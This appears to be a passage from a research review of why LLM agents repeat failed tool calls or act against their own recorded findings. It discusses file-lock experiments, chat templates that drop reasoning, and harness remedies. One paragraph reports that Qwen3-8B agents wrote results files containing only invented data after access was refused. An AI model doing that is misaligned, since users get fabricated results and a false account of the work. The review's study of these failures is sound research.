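Most of Qwen3-8B's mistakes without reasoning did not involve stale information. In 106 of its 112 violations involving log files, the latest lock value in the context was "locked" and no toggle had followed. When the researchers asked the model about unchanged files in a separate set of saved histories, it distinguished locked from unlocked almost perfectly. It could evidently read that a file was locked and still try to move it, much as the grid-world agent walked into walls it could identify. These are not necessarily contradicting actions, because the lock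 value came from the system's messages and the agent had not stated it as a finding.

An agent's earlier replies were more useful when it had to act without reasoning. Each model chose a command directly at 400 saved decisions, with or without its earlier replies in the context. With the replies, Qwen3-8B's violations fell from 21 to 6 and Qwen3.5-9B's from 39 to 4. Qwen3.5-9B's violations fell partly because it did less; its correct moves of log files also fell, from 40 to 27.

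### When the template deletes a finding

The templates supplied with Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 turn a conversation's separate messages into one text before the model receives it. By default, they keep earlier replies but remove earlier reasoning. The Qwen3 documentation reproduced in AlphaNeural's *Qwen3 8B GGUF* recommends removing this reasoning in conversations with several turns.

According to Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us*, the template keeps only the reasoning written after the latest user message that is not a tool result. In the file-lock task, the harness sent each command's result as a user message, so under the default setting the template removed all earlier reasoning whenever a new result arrived. If the harness had labelled the results as tool output, the template would have kept the reasoning until the user's next message.

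A template can therefore make an agent seem to contradict itself when it hasn't, just as a summarised history can. If an agent writes "The job has crashed" only in its reasoning, that finding may be gone from the context by the time the agent schedules a check, even though the transcript still shows it.

The rules also differ between models and versions. Qwen3.8 keeps earlier reasoning by default, according to FriendliAI's *Qwen3.8 Highlights*. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) notes that DeepSeek-v4-Flash keeps it only in conversations that involve tools.

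Some models perform about as well without their earlier reasoning, while others fail almost completely. Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, ran eight models on tasks in which a user makes a series of requests and the model calls tools to carry them out. Qwen3-8B succeeded in 34.4% of sessions with its earlier reasoning and 34.9% without it. Baichuan-M2-32B fell from 51.8% to 0.5%. Size does not explain the difference, because Qwen3-32B was as unaffected as Qwen3-8B. Qwen3 models may be unaffected because their training used histories without earlier reasoning, but Li, Jia and colleagues did not test this. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports a conflicting result for Qwen3-8B, which improved by about 3 to 5% on multi-turn tasks from the same benchmark when its earlier reasoning was kept.

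The effect of removing earlier reasoning also depends on the task. In *Think or Remember*, Wisznia, Groba Alonso and colleagues (2026) restarted agents from the same saved points with and without their earlier reasoning. On questions that require facts from several documents, removing it cut the share of fully correct answers by 9 to 23 percentage points in four models. On simulated science tasks, removing it helped gpt-oss-20b, which solved 20 of 88 tasks without its earlier reasoning and only 3 with it. The researchers used their own format for that model's history, which may have caused some of the failures.

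The effect of losing earlier reasoning probably depends partly on whether the agent's conclusions are recorded anywhere else. In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026), Wang, Luo and colleagues looked for signs that an agent later had to rework something, such as deriving a result again or making a new plan. They found them in 67.3% of cases where a conclusion existed only in the reasoning, and in 36.2% of cases where the agent had also put it into a file, code or a tool's output. In the file-lock task, the agent could always work out the locks again from the messages in its context, which may be why losing its reasoning affected it so little. The effect could be larger for an agent whose harness also summarises or clears old results.

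### A note that has become wrong

To test how agents treat a stale finding, Mouseli and Moayedi chose 150 decision points per model, each with an earlier note that correctly stated whether a particular file was locked. The model chose its next command in two versions of each situation. In one, nothing had happened to the file since the note. In the other, the latest message announced that a background job had just toggled the file's lock, which made the note wrong. The researchers added most of these announcements to saved histories.

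Half the notes said that the file was unlocked, and half said that it was locked. The table shows how often the agent moved the file, out of 75 cases each, when its notes stayed in the context:

| | Note says unlocked, no toggle | Note says unlocked, toggle locks the file | Note says locked, no toggle | Note says locked, toggle unlocks the file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 36 | 31 | 3 | 9 |
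| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 52 | 21 | 0 | 19 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, no reasoning | 33 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning | 40 | 1 | 0 | 8 |

Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 31 of 75 cases with its notes and in 10 with the notes removed. The notes made it more likely to move the file in general, including when the move was no longer safe. They did not make it less responsive to the toggle, because without notes it moved the file 10 times whether or not the toggle had happened. The notes did not have the same harmful effect on Qwen3.5-9B, which moved the newly locked file 17 times with them and 20 times without them.

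The experiment comes closest to counting contradicting actions in the cases where the agent had written that the file was locked, the note was still in its context, and the lock had not been toggled since. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the file anyway in 3 of 75 cases and Qwen3.5-9B in none. With reasoning, neither model did. When the researchers removed the notes, Qwen3-8B without reasoning moved the locked file 19 times and Qwen3.5-9B 10 times. So in this task, both models usually acted in line with a correct finding when it was in their context.

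The researchers measured the response to a toggle with what they call update sensitivity. When the toggle locks the file, this is the fall in the share of cases where the agent moves it. When the toggle unlocks the file, it is the rise in that share. The overall figure is the average of the two. For Qwen3-8B with notes and reasoning, it is:

½ × [(52 − 21)/75 + (19 − 0)/75] = 0.33

A score of zero means the toggle made no net difference. Even a careful agent would not normally score 1, because it might check the file first or deal with another file. For example, after a toggle that locked the file, Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning checked the file in 36 of 75 cases and moved it in only one.

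Reasoning before the command raised update sensitivity from 0.07 to 0.33 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.11 to 0.31 for Qwen3.5-9B. However, Qwen3-8B still moved the newly locked file 21 times. In all 21 cases, the background job had already toggled the same file earlier in the episode, and the model wrongly concluded in its reasoning that the file was unlocked, then acted on that conclusion. In 11 of them, the model mentioned that the toggle had happened "again" but still got the file's state wrong.

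The model might have been confusing the new announcement with the earlier one. To test this, the researchers labelled each announcement with its position, as in "Event after command 4", and stated in the instructions that each one described a separate event. The labels did not give the new lock value. With them, Qwen3-8B moved newly locked files 13 times instead of 26, and newly unlocked ones 26 times instead of 16. Its update sensitivity rose from 0.27 to 0.40. The figures without labels differ from those in the main test because the researchers ran both versions again, and long passages of reasoning can vary between runs. The labels had no clear effect when the model acted without reasoning. They also changed little for Qwen3.5-9B, which rarely made this mistake.

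### Following the plan over the fact

A model that writes reasoning also performs more computation before it acts, which might help whatever the text says. To find out whether the content matters, the researchers took 400 saved prompts per model and put different text before the command. The table shows the share of attempted moves and deletions that targeted a locked file:

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
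|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 40% |
| A row of dots as long as the model's own reasoning | 47% | 40% |
| An accurate table of every file's lock and location | 32% | 16% |
| The model's own reasoning | 6% | 4% |

These rates come from selected moments, so they can't be compared with the rates for whole episodes. The dots made little difference, which suggests that extra text alone does not explain why reasoning helps.

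The accurate table gave the model every lock value just before the command, but it helped much less than the model's own reasoning. Qwen3-8B's total violations rose from 21 to 32. With the table, the model checked files only 18 times instead of 155 and attempted many more moves, some of them on files the table listed as locked. Supplying the facts worked better in the rule-following test described earlier, where a list of them was enough for JEV and Qwen3.8-27B to choose correctly almost every time.

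The researchers then tested what happens when the reasoning conflicts with the history. They made pairs of histories that differed only in one file's lock in the opening message. The model wrote its reasoning for each history, and the researchers swapped the two pieces of reasoning.

With its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the unlocked file in 45 of 114 pairs and never moved the locked one. When given the reasoning written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs. Qwen3.5-9B moved the locked file in 41 of 104 pairs after the same swap, as many as when the file was unlocked. The opening message still said that the file was locked, but with the reasoning held fixed, changing the history changed whether the agent moved the file in at most two pairs. The grid-world agent also tended to follow transplanted reasoning.

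Qwen3-8B followed the transplanted reasoning even when it had to take a toggle into account, moving the locked file in 39 of 122 pairs. Qwen3.5-9B's behavior changed little in this version of the test. Its own reasoning rarely led it to move a file after a toggle, even an unlocked one, so the transplanted reasoning seldom contained a plan to move the file.

A swap replaces all the reasoning at once, including the facts and the plan. To isolate the facts, the researchers edited only the explicit statements about the file's lock in the model's own reasoning, changing "locked" to "unlocked" or the reverse. Across both models, the edit changed whether the agent moved the file in only one pair. In one edited example, Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning listed alpha.log as unlocked but still contained an instruction not to touch it and a statement that report.txt was the only unlocked file. The agent left alpha.log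 alone and locked report.txt.

This suggests that the plan in the current reasoning influences the next command more than an isolated statement of fact does. But the edit missed statements that covered several files at once or referred to the file as "it", so some support for the original lock value remained. Even so, when the file was locked, changing the statements to "unlocked" raised the log-probability of Qwen3-8B's command to move it by about 28% as much as the full swap did, though not enough to make that command the model's first choice. The facts may well matter more while the model is still forming its plan, but editing finished reasoning cannot test this.

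The researchers found a similar pattern in the notes that agents kept from earlier turns. They compared sentences that only stated a lock value with sentences that also contained an action word, such as "move" or "check". For Qwen3.5-9B acting without reasoning, keeping only the plain statements cut violations from 39 to 24 in 400 decisions, while keeping only the sentences that also had an action word cut them to 8. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 18, 14 and 9, too small a difference to be sure of.

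A plan from several steps earlier may have less influence than one the agent has just written. In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B to plan household tasks in a text simulation, then measured how much its internal activations changed when they removed the request and the plan from the context. On their scale, the difference fell from 0.453 just before the first action after the plan to 0.110 before the second. The plan may still have mattered after the drop, because the model's later text could repeat parts of it. In Qwen3-32B, the difference grew over time.

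The file-lock results suggest that an agent is less likely to schedule a check on the crashed job if it writes "The job has crashed, so there is nothing to wait for" than if it writes only "The job has crashed". If it instead adds "I will look at it again in thirty minutes", it will probably schedule the check. This is an extrapolation from two small models moving files in one simulated folder, and larger models managing real jobs may behave differently.

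## Repeating a tool call that has just failed

In the file-lock task, an agent's notes tended to influence its next command more when they contained an action word such as "move". A failed tool call is a complete action, and the usual harness leaves it in the context exactly as the agent wrote it, followed by an error message. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six small models and found that this record made them more likely to repeat the failed call, even though the error message ought to make them less likely to do so.

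The models in this study could reply only with a tool call, so they never stated a finding, and their repeated calls do not meet the four conditions for a contradicting action. But an agent that has written "this call cannot work" also has the failed call in its context, and the same effect could lead it to repeat the call despite its conclusion.

### Corrective gain

Gumaan built a simulated office with twelve tools for handling files, contacts, messages and a calendar. Each test case contains a goal, some steps that succeeded, a call that fails, and the call that would have worked. Gumaan made the failing calls by altering correct ones in fixed ways, such as writing `find_contacts` for `find_contact`, so every model was tested on the same mistakes. Gumaan then calculated the probability that each model gave to the failing call before and after the failure was in the context, without having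 the models generate anything.

The corrective gain is the difference between the two, on a logarithmic scale:

G = log P(call | context before the attempt) − log P(call | context with the failed call and its error)

The gain is positive if the failure made the call less likely, as it should, and negative if the failure made the call more likely.

The logarithms are natural, so a difference of one nat is a factor of e, about 2.72. The log-probability of a call is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and dividing by the number of tokens gives the average per token. Across the six models the gain averaged −1.03 nats per token, which means the record of the failure multiplied the probability of each token in the failed call by about 2.8 on average. Gumaan calls this a factor in the odds, but a difference between log-probabilities corresponds to a ratio of probabilities. For whole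 calls the average gain was −17.38 nats, a factor of about 35 million.

Gumaan also reports two figures that are easier to interpret. The first is the failed call's share of the combined probability of four calls, which are the failed call, the correct call and two other wrong ones. The second is how often the model writes the failed call token for token under greedy decoding, where it always picks the most probable token. Before the attempt, this rate was 0% for every model.

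| Model | Gain per token (nats) | Share among four calls, before | Share among four calls, after | Exact repetition, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −1.21 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 43% |
| SmolLM2-360M | −0.93 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −0.94 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | −1.47 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.92 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.71 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 27% |
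| Average | −1.03 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 19% |

The gain was negative in at least 90% of test cases for every model. Exact repetition varied much more between models, and nearly all of the 19% came from the three SmolLM2 models. Qwen3-0.6B had the most negative gain per token and never repeated a call exactly.

A call can become millions of times more likely and still be unlikely, because a long string starts from a tiny probability. Suppose a call has 17 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.3. The whole call then has a probability of 0.3^17, or about one in 770 million. If each token's probability rises by a factor of 2.8, to 0.84, the probability of the whole call rises to 0.84^17, or about 5%.

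Under greedy decoding, a single token can break the copy. Suppose the failed call began with `find_contacts` and the correct one begins with `find_contact`. After "find_contact", the failed call continues with an "s" and the correct call with an opening bracket. If the failure raises the probability of the "s" from 0.001 to 0.45 and the bracket still has 0.50, the model writes the bracket and avoids the mistake. (The numbers in both examples are invented.)

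### Copying and meaning

A failed call adds two things to the context: the text of the call and a message that it failed. To separate their effects, Gumaan also scored each call after a neutral message, "Call recorded." Let B be the call's log-probability before the attempt, N its log-probability after the call and the neutral message, and F its log-probability after the call and the error message. Then:

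F − B = (N − B) + (F − N)

The left side is the corrective gain with its sign reversed. On the right, the copying term, N − B, measures the effect of having the call's text in the context, and the meaning term, F − N, measures what changes when the message reports a failure. The copying term averaged 14.5 nats and the meaning term 2.8, so copying accounted for 83% of the rise.

The error messages made repetition slightly more likely still, so the meaning term was positive when it should have been negative. Gumaan suggests this may be because the messages mention the tool and the argument again. In a second test, three of the models had to repair short Python programs, and the error messages sometimes helped a little. For SmolLM2-360M, Python's error message lowered the failed program's log-probability by 0.67 nats, while copying raised it by 71 nats. Much of that copying would be useful in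 a repair, since each failed program was a single edit away from a working one.

Copying also raises the probability of the correct tool call, which usually shares most of its text with the failed one. The correct call's log-probability rose by 4.3 nats on average, but the failed call's rose by much more, so the correct call became less likely relative to the failed one.

In the two models Gumaan used for this test, neither shortening the error message nor lengthening it with a hint about the right argument clearly changed the probability of repetition. Quoting the failed call inside the error message, as some harnesses do, raised the call's log-probability by another 0.7 nats. The log-probability rose 3.3 nats more when the history contained the same failure twice than when it contained it once, and 4.0 nats more when it contained it three times.

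Gumaan explains the copying by induction heads, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues described in 2022. A model computes attention in many parallel units called heads, each with its own weights. When the latest token has appeared earlier in the context, an induction head gives a large weight to the token that followed the earlier appearance and makes the model more likely to write it next. If the context contains `write_file(path='reports/roster.md'` and the agent has just written `write_file(path=`, such a head makes `'reports` more likely. Once the agent has written that, the head makes the next piece of the old call more likely, and the copying can continue to the end.

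This explanation is plausible, but Gumaan measured only the models' output probabilities and did not locate any induction heads. Models also have heads that suppress copying, so knowing that a model has induction heads would not be enough to predict which effect is stronger after a failed call.

### Four remedies

If the text of the call causes most of the problem, a harness could leave it out. Gumaan replaced the failed call and its error message with a short line giving the tool's name and the kind of error. This lowered the call's log-probability by 13.2 nats, removing 76% of the effect. In the two models Gumaan tested further, a bare "[attempt 1 failed]" worked at least as well, so the benefit came from leaving out the call.

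A second remedy keeps the failed call in the context but prevents the model from writing it again. While the model generates text, the harness compares the tokens so far with each failed call and blocks the token that would complete a copy. It blocks only the last token because blocking the first would also rule out a corrected call that starts the same way.

The simplest remedy, telling the model not to repeat a failed call, made no measurable difference in the probability test. Gumaan relates this to earlier research on negative instructions, which found that naming something in a prompt can make a model more likely to mention it, even when the prompt forbids it. That explanation doesn't fit this test well, because the instruction referred only to "a call that has already failed" and didn't repeat the text of any call.

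The last remedy is to delete the failed attempt and let the agent try again from the earlier context. Gumaan compared all four remedies on 24 tasks in which Qwen2.5-0.5B chose its own calls, using greedy decoding and at most six steps per task. In the table, a repeat is a failed call identical to an earlier failed call in the same run, and a loop is a run that used all its steps and repeated an action.

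| What the harness did | Tasks solved | Failed calls that were repeats | Runs ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the call and the error | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Added "do not repeat" | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Described the failure instead | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Blocked the failed call | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Described and blocked | 33% | 7% | 4% |
| Deleted the attempt | 33% | 80% | 67% |

(One passage of the paper states that the instruction increased repetition and that describing the failure raised success, but the results table shows the reverse.)

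Blocking clearly reduced repeats but did not help the agent solve more tasks. In one task, the agent had to convert 88 kilometres to miles and save the answer. It passed the number to the file tool as `str(54.6806)`, which the tool rejected, and under the usual harness it wrote the same call five times. With the call blocked, it kept the mistake and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument. Describing the failure did not help in this task either. The agent again wrote the original call five times, so it could evidently make the same mistake without a copy of the call to work from.

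The instruction was the only remedy that improved success, with a gain of 17 points (95% interval 4 to 33). Gumaan concludes that the instruction is not a remedy for repetition, but the test was too small to settle that. Comparing the same tasks with and without the instruction gave an interval from 44 points fewer repeats to 12 points more. The effect of describing the failure was also uncertain, with an interval from 32 points fewer repeats to 2 points more.

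### Why deleting the attempt made repetition worse

Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, recommends clearing the context before a retry. Yang uses a mathematical model to prove that a clean restart is always better. The proof assumes that each step is more likely to fail when an earlier failed attempt is still in the context, so it does not show that the assumption is true.

Yang's evidence from real data is weak. The company Verdent reported that its coding agent solved 76.1% of tasks on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If every attempt had an independent 76.1% chance of success, three attempts would solve 98.6%. Yang attributes the shortfall to the failed attempts in the context and calculates from the two scores how much those failures lowered the chance of success on later attempts, so the model is certain to match the scores. But some tasks may be too hard for the agent however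 often it tries. Yang's own figures for another coding agent, USEagent, show an even larger shortfall when every attempt started afresh. It solved 33.2% of tasks in one attempt and 49.5% in five, when independent attempts would have solved 86.7%.

In Gumaan's test, deleting the failed attempt restored the exact context in which the agent had made the mistake. Greedy decoding is deterministic, so the agent made the same mistake again. The 80% repeat rate is about as high as six steps allow, because the first failure in a run is never a repeat. If one step succeeds and the next five fail identically, four of the five failures are repeats. With random sampling, a clean restart could produce a different call.

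This result also complicates the claim that the failure record backfires. In the probability test, no model would have written the failing call beforehand under greedy decoding, because Gumaan had constructed the mistakes. In a real run, the agent has just chosen the failed call, so it would choose it again without any record of the failure. The usual record reduced repeats to 31%, from 80% with no record, so it seems to help with mistakes the agent makes itself. Results from the 24 tasks suggest that harness designers could reduce repeats further by leaving out the text of the call, but the evidence is inconclusive.

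### A puzzle with false feedback

In an earlier experiment, incorrect feedback was associated with fewer loops. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (Zenkri and Brock, 2026) gave language models a mechanical puzzle called a lockbox, which has four moving parts. Whether a part can move depends on the positions of the others. These dependencies are hidden from the model, which has 20 steps to free the target part.

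In a simulated version of the puzzle, GPT-4o chose which part to move and received a written description of the result. With accurate descriptions, it solved the puzzle in 23.3% of trials. The researchers then randomly reversed the reported outcome of some moves without changing how the puzzle worked. Success was highest, at about 2.85 times the original rate, when they reversed 40% of the reports, and it fell when they reversed more.

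The researchers counted a loop whenever a sequence of at least three actions occurred twice in a trial. Loops appeared in about 80% of trials with accurate feedback, and they were about 26% less frequent at the best error rate. When a part is stuck, an accurate report describes the same state as before, so the agent has little reason in its context to try something else. A false report can break that pattern by accident. This agrees with Gumaan's result that an agent is most likely to repeat itself when a failure leaves its context unchanged.

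However, fewer loops may not have caused the higher success rate. Success could also reduce the number of loops, since a solved trial presumably ends early and leaves fewer steps in which a loop could occur. Zenkri and Brock treat their result as a possible mechanism, not as a sign of better reasoning.

They also ran the puzzle on a real robot with the reasoning model o1. It solved 80% of trials whether it received camera images, images with depth information or an exact description of the parts. It needed 11 steps to reach that rate with camera images and 15 with the exact description. Each kind of input had ten trials, so this is at most weak evidence that a reasoning model benefits from imperfect observations.

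### Larger models

The largest model Gumaan tested has 1.7 billion parameters, and within the SmolLM2 family the effect weakened as the models grew. A line fitted to the results for all six models reaches zero at 37.6 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time moves that point to between 20 and 79 billion. Gumaan therefore advises against using the 37.6 billion figure as a prediction.

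In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) later calculated the corrective gain for open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and found the opposite sign. The gain averaged +0.45 nats per token in their smaller group of models and +0.52 in the larger group. The record of a failure therefore usually made the failed call less likely, though it made the call more likely in about 12% of cases.

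Size may not fully explain the difference. In Woo and colleagues' test cases, the failed call was often the one the task required, and it failed for a reason such as a dropped connection. A model would probably have given such a call a high probability before the failure, so that probability had more room to fall than the probability of one of Gumaan's constructed mistakes. Neither study reports the gain for the largest commercial models, or separately for models that reason before they act, so the harmful effect remains unproven for either group. In Jha and colleagues' transcripts, agents built on much larger models did repeat failed calls, but we can't tell from a transcript whether copying caused the repetition.

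Larger models can also make the opposite mistake and fail to retry when they should. Woo and colleagues tested six models with 7 to 35 billion parameters on temporary errors, where the same call would have worked if repeated. Five of the six repeated it in at most 37% of cases. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), where tools time out at random, gpt-oss-20b never retried immediately after a timeout.

Woo and colleagues also tested how a harness should report a failure. They wrote a note that restated the call and its error and added a sentence about what to do, such as retrying or telling the user. In one version, the note replaced the failed call. In another, the harness kept the call and put the note after it in a new user message. Most models did well with either version, but two Llama models did not. After an error that no retry could fix, they chose to stop and tell the user in these shares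 of cases:

| Model | Usual harness | Note replaces the call | Call kept, note in a new message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2% | 0% | 98% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 95% | 2% | 100% |

(The 2% for Llama-3.1-8B comes from an earlier set of test cases.)

Removing the failed call can therefore cause the behaviour it is meant to prevent. This note repeated the call's arguments, so the comparison with Gumaan's description is not exact. For Llama-3.1-8B, the position of the text mattered more than its wording. The instruction "Do not call any tool again" never made it stop, but a new user message after the failed call made it stop in 59 of 60 cases. Three failed calls in a row also made it stop in 58 of 60 cases, although repeated failures had strengthened copying in Gumaan's small models.

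Other harnesses intervene only after the agent has repeated a call several times. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) describes a notice that appears after three identical calls in a row and tells the agent to examine the previous result before retrying. The delay allows a sensible retry, but the context already contains three copies of the call when the notice appears.

Woo and colleagues tested the new message on a coding agent that had to fetch data from a service that always refused access. They used Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on six tasks each. With the message, the agent reported the problem after a single request in all 12 runs. Without it, the 8B model made an average of 7.7 requests and reported the problem in 67% of runs, while the 32B model made an average of 3.8 and reported it in 50%. The 8B model also wrote a results file in 33% of runs and the 32B model in 50%, though these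 files could only contain invented data.

The agent could read in the note that retrying would not help and that it should inform the user, so it did not have to work this out itself. Instead, the harness used rules to identify the kind of error from its text. The researchers wrote these rules without having seen the error messages in ToolMaze, a benchmark they then used to test the harness. On ToolMaze, the harness attached the right advice to 29.8% of visible errors, the wrong advice to 3.9%, and no advice to the rest. The wrong advice was to retry calls that had failed permanently.

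## What a long history does to the next action

In Gumaan's tests, the failed call came after only a few other steps. A working agent may have hundreds of earlier steps in its context, and this long history could make its next action worse. The model may overlook text because of its position in the context, imitate its own earlier turns, make more mistakes after seeing earlier mistakes, or give up a commitment it has kept for many steps. Any of these could make an agent less reliable over a long run, but it is less clear that they explain why an agent would ignore a finding it wrote a step or two earlier.

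### Where the finding sits

In 2023, Liu and colleagues found that language models answered questions about a long input less accurately when the relevant passage was in the middle than when it was at the beginning or end, an effect now known as "lost in the middle". Their inputs were at most about 6,000 tokens long, which is short by current standards, and some later studies with much longer inputs did not find the effect.

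Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, traced the disagreement to how full the context was. They surrounded short passages such as "Julie is younger than Julian. Samantha is younger than Julie" with irrelevant text. One question asked for a stated fact (is Julie younger than Julian?), and another required combining two facts (is Samantha younger than Julian?). They placed the passage at the beginning, middle or end of the input, which filled between 6% and 100% of the model's context window, the most text it can take in at once.

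All six models did worse on passages in the middle, most clearly when the input took up no more than half the context window. In fuller contexts, passages at the beginning lost their advantage, and accuracy depended mainly on how close the passage was to the end. When a model could answer the matching question about a stated fact, position had little effect on the reasoning question, so the models mostly had trouble finding the information.

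An agent's latest finding is normally close to the end of its context. If an agent with a 100,000-token history writes "The job has crashed" 500 tokens before its next call, the finding is in the last 0.5% of the text, where this account predicts the least trouble. Position could matter more if a large tool result came between the finding and the next call. A 40,000-token log would push the finding well back from the end, even though only one step had passed.

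These tests are a limited guide to how agents behave, because each question identified the fact to look for. An agent choosing its next tool call has to recall the relevant finding without being prompted.

The effect of position may also change with training. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) attributes models' weak recall of the middle of an input to the kinds of recall that training tasks demand, not to a loss of information over long inputs. Training on tasks that need long-term recall favours the beginning of the input, while training on tasks that depend on recent information favours the end. The strength of the effect varies with the task and input length, according to the review of earlier work in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026).

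### Imitation of earlier turns

Language models can learn a task from examples in their prompt. If a prompt contains three questions with answers in a certain style, the model will usually answer a fourth in the same style. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, argue that models also treat their own earlier turns as examples to follow, whether or not those turns were good. They call this conversational inertia.

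Their evidence comes partly from attention. When a model writes the tenth token of a reply, their "diagonal attention" measure adds up the attention it gives to roughly the fifth to fifteenth tokens of each of its earlier replies. A model copying its earlier replies should attend to the corresponding places in them. As the history grew, the models gave a larger share of their attention to their earlier replies, while the share given to the user's messages stayed about the same.

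Wan and colleagues then varied how much history an agent kept in eight text-based games and tasks. The table shows scores for Qwen3-8B without thinking:

| History in the agent's context | Maze | Online shop | Household tasks | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As much as possible | 39.0 | 23.3 | 61.0 | 54.4 |
| The last six rounds | 74.0 | 40.0 | 68.2 | 64.9 |
| Cleared to the last round on reaching twelve | 83.0 | 44.4 | 67.7 | 68.9 |
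| Cleared in the same way, with summaries added | 78.0 | 46.5 | 71.0 | 68.8 |

In the maze, the agent moves one cell at a time, and each observation gives its position, the goal's position and the adjacent walls. It can therefore often choose a sensible move without any history, so clearing the history does little harm. Other tasks depend more on memory, and some models use it better. GPT-4o-mini also had its highest average with periodic clearing, but it did best with the longest history in the online shop and the household tasks.

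The attention evidence is correlational, and Wan and colleagues do not claim to have proved that diagonal attention causes the poor results. Agents often write every reply in the same format, so a model may attend to the corresponding place in an earlier reply just to match the format. Clearing the history reduced diagonal attention by 7%, but it also shortened the context and removed old mistakes, either of which could have raised the scores.

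Wan and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B to prefer the actions it chose with a short history over those it chose with a long one. This lowered diagonal attention by more than 10% and raised the average score from 68.9 to 72.5 when the history was periodically cleared. With the longest history, the trained model averaged 59.0, below the untrained model's 64.9 with six rounds. Either the training left much of the imitation in place, or a long history also hurts performance in other ways.

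A test with invented histories is better evidence of imitation. The researchers started the agent from the same place in the maze each time, but gave it one of two histories. One showed it reaching that place efficiently by going left twice and up twice, and the other showed it wasting four moves by going right, left, right and left. Over the next 60 steps, agents with the wasteful history did much worse than those with the efficient one. With a six-round window they scored 3.1, compared with 32.8 under periodic clearing.

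The planted moves dropped out of the six-round window after six more moves, so by then the agent had presumably filled the window with similar moves of its own. An agent that goes back and forth in the opening also sees fewer cells, but a difference of a few cells seems unlikely to explain such a large and lasting effect.

Imitation could explain why an agent neglects a recent finding, which the finding's position in the context cannot. Suppose an agent has checked a job every thirty minutes for ten hours and then writes, "The job has crashed." Its context now contains one sentence that makes another check pointless and twenty examples of scheduling one. A strong tendency to imitate those examples could outweigh the sentence. This would be a larger-scale version of the effect of a single copied call, described in the previous section. Wan and colleagues did not record whether their agents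 had stated findings, so their results make this explanation plausible but do not test it.

A long history can also keep an agent acting on a conclusion it should give up. In one household task, an agent got an unexpected result, decided that the task was impossible and wrote "exit" repeatedly until the harness cleared the history. Clearing the history helped because the conclusion was wrong. Each "exit" followed from that conclusion, so these were not contradicting actions.

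### Whether summaries help

Summaries made almost no difference to Qwen3-8B's average score, which was 68.8 with them and 68.9 without. They helped a little in the shop and the household tasks but hurt in the maze. Wan and colleagues conclude that when summarising helps an agent, it does so mainly by clearing the history.

A harder test applied the same methods to a research agent that answered questions by searching the web. When the harness kept six recent rounds after each clearing, the agent scored 29.3 without summaries and 28.1 with them. When it kept no recent rounds, the agent scored 25.0 without summaries and 27.7 with them. The standard errors were between 1.5 and 2.0, so either difference could be due to chance.

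With only summaries to rely on, the agent did answer before its step limit more often (64% of cases, up from 29%), but those early answers were less accurate (37%, down from 56%). The researchers examined the summaries from 15 failed runs. Ten described uncertain matters as definite, and seven left out important searches that had led nowhere.

A summary of an agent's history can turn "this might be the right TV series" into "this is the right TV series". An agent that then answers with that series is following the finding in its context, so the error is in the summary. An agent may also repeat a failed search because the summary omitted the first attempt.

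### The Pokémon agent

Agents built on larger models may also repeat themselves after a long history. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on those models, describes an agent playing Pokémon Blue that tended to repeat actions from its history once its context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens. The report calls this observation anecdotal.

*A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) reprints Google's description of the harness. The harness kept the agent's actions in the context and replaced them with a summary every 100 turns. Every 25 turns, a second instance of Gemini read the same context, criticised the agent's play and tried to point out errors such as hallucinations. The agent still repeated itself despite the summaries and criticism.

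This fits Wan and colleagues' account of imitation, but it does not show that the length of the history was the cause. A player in such a game often has good reason to repeat an action, for example when walking down a corridor. Later parts of the game may also be harder than earlier ones. Separating these possibilities would require testing the agent at the same point in the game with a long history and with a short one.

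### When clearing the history causes repetition

In a newer experiment on Qwen3-8B, Chen, Singh and colleagues (*DeLoop*, 2026) found that removing history made repetition more common. They used CodeGym, a benchmark that turns programming problems into tasks an agent solves through tool calls. They counted a loop whenever an agent repeated an earlier call with the same arguments and received exactly the same result.

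In one run, the agent had to count groups of online servers on a grid. It asked for the next unvisited server and received the position (3, 0). It should then have marked that server as visited, but it made the same request twice more and received the same answer each time.

| History in the agent's context | Runs with a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 29.0% | 31.7% |
| Older rounds dropped, six of twelve kept | 37.0% | 28.3% |
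| Older steps summarised | 57.3% | 25.1% |
| Older steps cut off at 4,096 tokens | 65.3% | 18.0% |

Chen and colleagues tested what an agent used its history for at 300 saved decision points, all taken after the harness had shortened that history. They had the agent choose its next action with and without the record of its latest completed call. The agent repeated that call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it. In this setting, having the record of an action made the agent much less likely to repeat it.

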